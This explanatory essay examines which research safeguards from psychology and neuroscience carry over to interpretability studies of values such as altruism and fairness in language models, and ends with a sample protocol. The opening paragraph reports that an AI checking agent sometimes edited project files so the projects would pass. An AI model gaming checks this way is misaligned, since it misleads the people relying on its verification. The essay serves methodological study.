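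The checking agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found, and reported 51 that they had missed. However, in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass. Its test of generalisation was also lenient, since one successful example in a new model was enough to pass.

None of the ten published projects looked for honesty, altruism or fairness, so the exercise doesn't tell us whether the value-related results would replicate. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector gives some independent support to the idea that steering can make a model more generous. But they used a different model and built the vector from moral dilemmas, so their experiment doesn't directly replicate the work on System 2 features in Llama. A direct replication would rerun the original analysis on Llama, then repeat it with newly written prompts and a newly trained autoencoder.

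### Other models and other training runs

A result that replicates in one model may not hold in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs of each model differed only in random seed. He looked for attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. These heads are simple and useful for predicting almost any text.

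Such heads appeared in every model after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Trott measured where the heads attended but did not test whether the models depended on them.

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so a claim that a particular head carries honesty can't apply directly to another model. A claim that similar models develop honesty heads in their middle layers could apply to other models, but researchers would have to test it. Previous-token heads are an easy case for this kind of general claim. Values depend more on what a model's developers trained it to do, so there is less reason to expect every model to implement them alike.

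Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's overall algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. They also cite a finding that separately trained autoencoders learn different individual features, although together the features cover similar parts of activation space. A second autoencoder might therefore give Zhang and colleagues a different list of System 2 features, even if the combined steering direction stayed much the same.

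Testing a model on thousands of prompts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose researchers want to know how much a certain intervention changes giving in language models generally. If they test M models on n prompts each, the uncertainty of their average is

√(σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(M × n))

Here σ_b is how much the true effect varies between models, and σ_w is how much the measured effect varies between prompts within a model. As an invented example, let σ_b be 10 percentage points and σ_w be 30. With one model and 1,000 prompts, the uncertainty is about 10 points. With a million prompts it is still about 10 points, because adding prompts reduces only the uncertainty from variation between prompts. With ten models and 100 prompts each, also 1,000 in total, it falls to 3.3 points.

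In this respect, the altruism study is like a brain imaging study that scanned one person thousands of times. Sanfey and colleagues had only 19 participants, but they could at least see how much people differed. Ma and colleagues studied six models, but these came from three families, and models in a family usually share much of their design and training data. The six models may therefore provide little more evidence about models in general than three independent models would.

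Studying one model is enough if the claim is only about that model. A company that wants to know whether its own chatbot will be honest with customers can study that chatbot alone. The prompts must represent how customers will use the chatbot, and the company will have to repeat the analysis when it replaces the model.

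## Which safeguards carry over to neural networks

Psychologists and neuroscientists developed their safeguards for experiments in which data are scarce. Data about a single language model are very easy to collect, but evidence about other models is hard to get. How well a safeguard carries over depends largely on whether it needs evidence about one model or about others too.

### What is easier and harder than in a brain

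In his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists reasons his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record and change any neuron at will, and he can study exactly the same network as other laboratories. Olah and his colleagues all know that unit 447 in one layer of the image network InceptionV1 detects cars, whereas a neuroscientist can't examine a neuron that someone else found in another animal. Checking a colleague's work is also fairly quick. The human experts who tested Bai and colleagues' checking agent took 2.2 hours per project on average.

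Null models are easy to run for the same reasons. Besides randomising a whole network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these need at most one extra run of the model. Neuroscientists have no equivalent of the untrained network, because they can't scan the same participant with an untrained brain.

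Comparing findings across studies is harder with neural networks than with brains. The insula is in roughly the same place in everyone, so researchers can use a coordinate from one study in the next. But a feature's number doesn't identify the same feature in another model, or even in a second autoencoder trained on the same model. Findings can also stop being true when a company retrains its model, sometimes without changing the model's name.

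### Separate data for selection and testing

Researchers avoid circular analysis by choosing components with one set of data and measuring their effect with another. This safeguard carries over directly to language models, where it usually requires only some new prompts, whereas brain imaging researchers may have to set aside half of their scans.

But the two sets must differ in more than their individual prompts. If researchers generate 1,000 dictator games from one template and split them at random, a feature that responds to a quirk of the template will pass in both halves. Holding out whole templates, games or sources of text is safer. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, repeated 102 of its experimental conditions on a second text collection. One finding, about line breaks, held only in the original collection.

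Software can also undo the separation between training and test examples without anyone noticing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that the two overlap in delphi, a package for labelling features automatically.

### Correction for multiple comparisons

Correction for multiple comparisons carries over in altered form. It is still needed, since testing eight million features at P < 0.001 would produce about 8,000 false positives. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.000000006.

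In a study of 19 people, only a large difference could pass a corrected threshold. With a language model, researchers can add prompts until almost any difference passes. Suppose a feature's average activation on fair and unfair offers differs by 0.02 standard deviations. With 200,000 independent prompts of each kind, the difference is 6.3 times its standard error, which passes the corrected threshold of about 5.8. The difference is real but probably too small to matter, so researchers also need to set a minimum effect size in advance.

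Researchers can replace Bonferroni with a less conservative permutation test. They shuffle the "fair" and "unfair" labels, record the largest difference in any feature, and repeat this many times. A difference found with the original labels counts as real only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. The method accounts for features that rise and fall together, and it needs no new model runs because the activations are already stored. Like any correction, it will miss some features with real but weak effects.

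### Selectivity across a wide range of text

One safeguard against weak reverse inferences is to estimate how often a component is active when the named process is absent. This carries over directly to neural networks, and it works better for them than for brains. Poldrack had to count results in published papers, while an interpretability researcher can measure the rate by running the model on millions of passages.

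The choice of comparison passages still matters a great deal. Suppose a feature is active on 60 percent of passages about sharing money fairly, 0.5 percent of ordinary web text and 40 percent of arithmetic problems about division. The Bayes factor for fairness is 120 compared with web text, but only 1.5 compared with division problems. If researchers compared only with ordinary text, the feature would look highly selective for fairness, although it may have more to do with division. They therefore need to add near misses, such as passages about equal division without people and unfair treatment without numbers.

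Labelling takes the most work, because someone has to decide which passages involve fairness. Automatic scores for feature labels cannot fully replace this work. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* describes structural shortcuts in the data behind such scores, which can let a scorer do well regardless of the label's content. The database also covers only one model and one set of features, so a new autoencoder requires a new database.

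### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This is meant to stop them from trying analyses until one works, or from presenting an unexpected result as a prediction. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal Cortex introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

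Ordinary preregistration may achieve less than its advocates hoped. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. Registered reports look more effective. The paper cites a comparison in which 44 percent of registered reports had positive results, against 96 percent of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which could explain some of that gap.

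*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity, although many researchers worry that fixed plans make for dull science.

Preregistration has an obvious weakness with language models because someone can run the whole experiment in minutes and register it afterwards. The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro (2026) replies in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it lets researchers try many versions of an experiment without leaving a trace.

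Her example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, she found effects ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check, even though most of the other combinations would give different results.

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to report the exact model version, the full prompts, the rule for handling refusals, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Interpretability researchers would also need to report the layer, the autoencoder, the rule for selecting features and the steering strength. Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can still lie about their pilot tests. A stronger version of the template would have another group write the test prompts and keep them secret until the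 plan is public.

Some interpretability researchers already preregister their work. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a result opposite to its prediction about the geometry of sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model. Mahale drafted two abstracts before running the circuit study, one for each outcome. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends numerical pass marks so that researchers can't quietly replace a claim that fails with a weaker one that passes.

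The preregistered speech transcription study *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) adds a check, run after the experiment, that the manipulation took place. In the value heads study, recording the heads' outputs would have shown whether the masks were active during the text prediction test.

Preregistration carries over to neural networks if researchers also disclose their pilot tests. Its drawbacks, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), include more stress and longer projects, and AI venues did not require it when that paper appeared. Registered reports fit less well, because a company may replace a model while reviewers are still reading the plan. They make the most sense for expensive experiments and for claims that a company or regulator intends to rely on.

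### Many analysts

Giving the same data to many analysts shows how much a conclusion depends on analytic choices. The main difficulty is recruiting the analysts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a finance project with 164 teams, in which the variation in results between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

This safeguard carries over to neural networks in a different form, because one person can run thousands of analyses, as Mahale did. AI agents can also choose how to analyze the data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents with different models and instructions tested the same hypotheses on the same data and often disagreed about whether the data supported them. Researchers can change one of an agent's instructions and see whether its conclusion changes, which would be hard to do with human teams.

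Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between teams, since copies of one model may share a blind spot. If none of them includes a non-social control, 150 matching reports won't reveal the omission. Someone also has to decide which analyses are defensible. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, one agent lists the possible choices and another checks whether each is valid. Without such a check, poor analyses can exaggerate the disagreement, as the ten-connection circuits did in Mahale's study.

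### Null results

The need to publish null results, which counters publication bias, carries over directly to neural networks. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98 percent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 percent of negative ones. An interpretability researcher can discard hundreds of failed runs in an afternoon without considering any of them a study, so an automatic log of every run would be more useful than a promise to write up failures.

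*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) provides an example of such a record, a table that marks every analysis as preregistered, exploratory or a pilot and includes results that were unclear or impossible to score. In one preregistered check, the researchers compared the overlap they had measured for a changed digit with the overlap from other changes. Swapping a word produced 0.89 times as much overlap, and adding random noise produced 1.07 times as much. They classed the effect as generic, though without this check it might have looked specific to digits.

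The main drawback of reporting null results is that they take up readers' time, because many are caused by bugs. A null result is informative only if the intervention worked and the test could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

### Larger samples and meta-analysis

Larger samples reduce the influence of chance, and meta-analysis combines studies too small to settle a question alone, but both carry over poorly to neural networks. Supporting a general claim requires testing more models, not just more prompts, and it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. Trott defines an individual model by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Nobody has a list of the possible combinations to sample from at random, and training large models just to fill out a sample would be extremely expensive.

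The usual meta-analysis of brain scans pools locations in a common coordinate system, so it is impossible without shared anatomy. Trott suggests five other ways components of different models might correspond. They could perform the same function, lie at a similar depth, appear at a similar stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or have a similar geometry.

Function is probably the most practical basis for pooling studies of values. Researchers would search each model afresh, suppress the components they found, and report how much equal splitting fell compared with suppressing matched random components. A meta-analysis could then combine these effects. Laboratories would have to agree on the behavioural tests, and some models would be obsolete by the time enough had been studied.

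### What cognitive neuroscience offers besides statistics

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, worry more about incomplete explanations than false positives. They argue that many interpretability studies find a component that affects behaviour and stop there. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits take part in speech processing, but understood what the parts do much better once they proposed the steps involved.

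One recommended safeguard is to describe a mechanism at four levels, adapted from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio: the problem the system solves, the algorithm, its basic operations, and the components that carry them out. For a dictator game, the algorithm might be to work out both players' payoffs for each possible gift and then lower the score of gifts that leave the payoffs unequal. If so, some component should track the difference between the payoffs, even when the total changes. The label "altruism feature" doesn't give a prediction that precise.

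Vilas and colleagues also call for severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would probably fail. At a minimum, the hypothesis should predict different results for a trained model than for an untrained one. Researchers can also check whether a method rejects wrong explanations by testing it on a network whose design they know. Lindsay had proposed something similar for neuroscience in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), as she saw little evidence that the field's common analysis tools work.

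Two years later, Hu and colleagues class the framework as a high-level approach and say there is still no general logic for getting from results to mechanisms. Their first principle is to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and another is to study how components depend on each other. They cite an experiment on mice preparing a movement during a delay. Silencing a planning area on one side of the brain disrupted its activity only briefly, but when researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could evidently restore the other's activity, so silencing only one would have made it look dispensable.

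This advice is easier to use than a list of levels, but it is still untested. Neither group compares studies that follow its recommendations with studies that don't.

### Objections to importing these standards

One objection is that confirmatory standards would stifle exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory. It would be fair to judge the altruism study's search for features by this lower standard, but the claim that the features represent altruism has to meet the confirmatory standard.

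Another objection is that an intervention can be useful without targeting a value's true location. A developer who wants a more generous chatbot may not care whether a steering vector matches the model's normal mechanism. The developer still needs baselines, since a prompt or a random direction might work as well, and should check for side effects. Location matters more for monitoring a model for unfairness, because a monitor that watches only the located features will miss unfair decisions the model reaches by another route.

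The comparison with brains may mislead. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah says he has learned a lot from neuroscience but advises paying careful attention to the differences. Calling a group of features a "region", for example, suggests a stable part that other models share. But some of the warnings don't depend on the analogy. Linear probing and pattern decoding are essentially the same method, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so they have the same statistical problems.

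### A protocol for a claim about fairness

Suppose researchers believe that a model values fairness, meaning that it gives weight to equal outcomes in many settings, and that it relies on a particular set of 200 features when it does. They publish the following plan, including the thresholds, before running the main tests. The numbers are invented.

The researchers first test the model's behaviour, without looking inside it. The model divides money, assigns unpopular shifts and allocates scarce medicine, with each problem worded in ten ways. In each setting, the researchers measure how much larger the total benefit of an unequal option must be before the model chooses it. If that amount depends more on the wording than on the stakes, or if the preference for equality appears only in money games, there is no stable value to locate and they stop the project.

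If the behaviour is stable, the researchers select features using the money and shift problems. They compare cases where the model chose the equal option with cases where it didn't. They never tell the model to be fair, because that would mix fairness with following instructions. The features must then predict the model's choices in the medicine problems, which played no part in the selection. If the features can't, they are probably specific to the money and shift problems.

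To measure selectivity, the researchers record how active the features are on a million ordinary passages and on several kinds of near miss, including division problems, descriptions of symmetrical objects and polite refusals. They require a Bayes factor of at least 10 against each kind. A feature set fails if it is nearly as active on division problems as on passages about fairness, even when it is almost inactive on ordinary text.

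The researchers then use two baselines. For the first, they repeat the search on copies of the model that keep its trained word vectors but have randomised layers, using the original model's choices as labels. If features from those copies predict the choices equally well, the prediction needs only the words in the prompt, and the original features are not evidence of a learned mechanism. For the second, they draw 1,000 random sets of 200 features from the trained model, matched to the chosen set by layer and by how often and how strongly they are active.

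The researchers then change the features in both directions, staying within the range of activations that the model reaches by itself, and confirm from the recordings that the changes took place. As a non-social control, the model divides the same sums between two savings accounts that belong to one person. Unlike the bat-and-ball questions in the altruism study, this task has no single correct answer. The measure of interest is

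specific effect = change in equal splits between people − change in equal splits between accounts

If suppressing the features lowers equal splits between people by 30 percentage points and equal splits between accounts by 8, the specific effect is 22 points. If 3 of the 1,000 matched random sets produce an effect at least that large, p is 4/1,001, or about 0.004, which passes a threshold of 0.01. If 60 of them do, p is about 0.06 and the claim fails. It also fails if the two kinds of split change equally, because the features then affect division in general.

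The researchers may instead find that amplifying the features increases equal splits but suppressing them changes nothing. In that case, the features can steer the model, but the researchers haven't shown that it relies on them. A second set of features may be compensating, as with the two sides of the mouse brain. The researchers can search for such a set and suppress both together. If equal splits still don't fall, they should drop the claim that the model relies on the original set.

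Passing these tests would still leave several possible labels. Two further problems can separate them. In one, the model chooses between A, which gives it and its partner $40 each, and B, which gives it $40 and its partner $60. In the other, it divides $100 with a partner who did three quarters of the work. Amplifying the features should have different effects depending on what they do:

| What the features do | Choice between A and B | Partner's share of the $100 |
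|---|---|---|
| Favour equal payoffs | More A | Moves towards $50 |
| Weigh the partner's payoff | More B | Rises, perhaps beyond $75 |
| Reward contribution | No change | Moves towards $75 |
| Favour numbers near 50 | No change | Moves towards $50 |

Only the pattern in the top row supports the original claim. Someone might reasonably call the pattern in the third row fairness too, but it would be a different value from the one the researchers named.

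The researchers then repeat the analysis with every combination of three autoencoders, two selection rules, four ways of suppressing features and two sets of prompts, 48 in all. Mahale proposes that evidence is fit for a regulatory filing only if a large enough share of defensible analyses give the same statement. The loosest standard in that study is 80 percent, which here means at least 39 of the 48. If fewer agree, the claim depends too much on how the researchers looked for the features.

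Finally, the researchers repeat the procedure on a model from another family, searching for features from scratch. A failure there would refute a general claim about language models but not the claim about the original model. When the developer retrains the original model, the researchers have to test the claim again. They can start with the old features, but if those no longer work, they need to search again before they can tell whether the model has lost its fairness or represents it differently.
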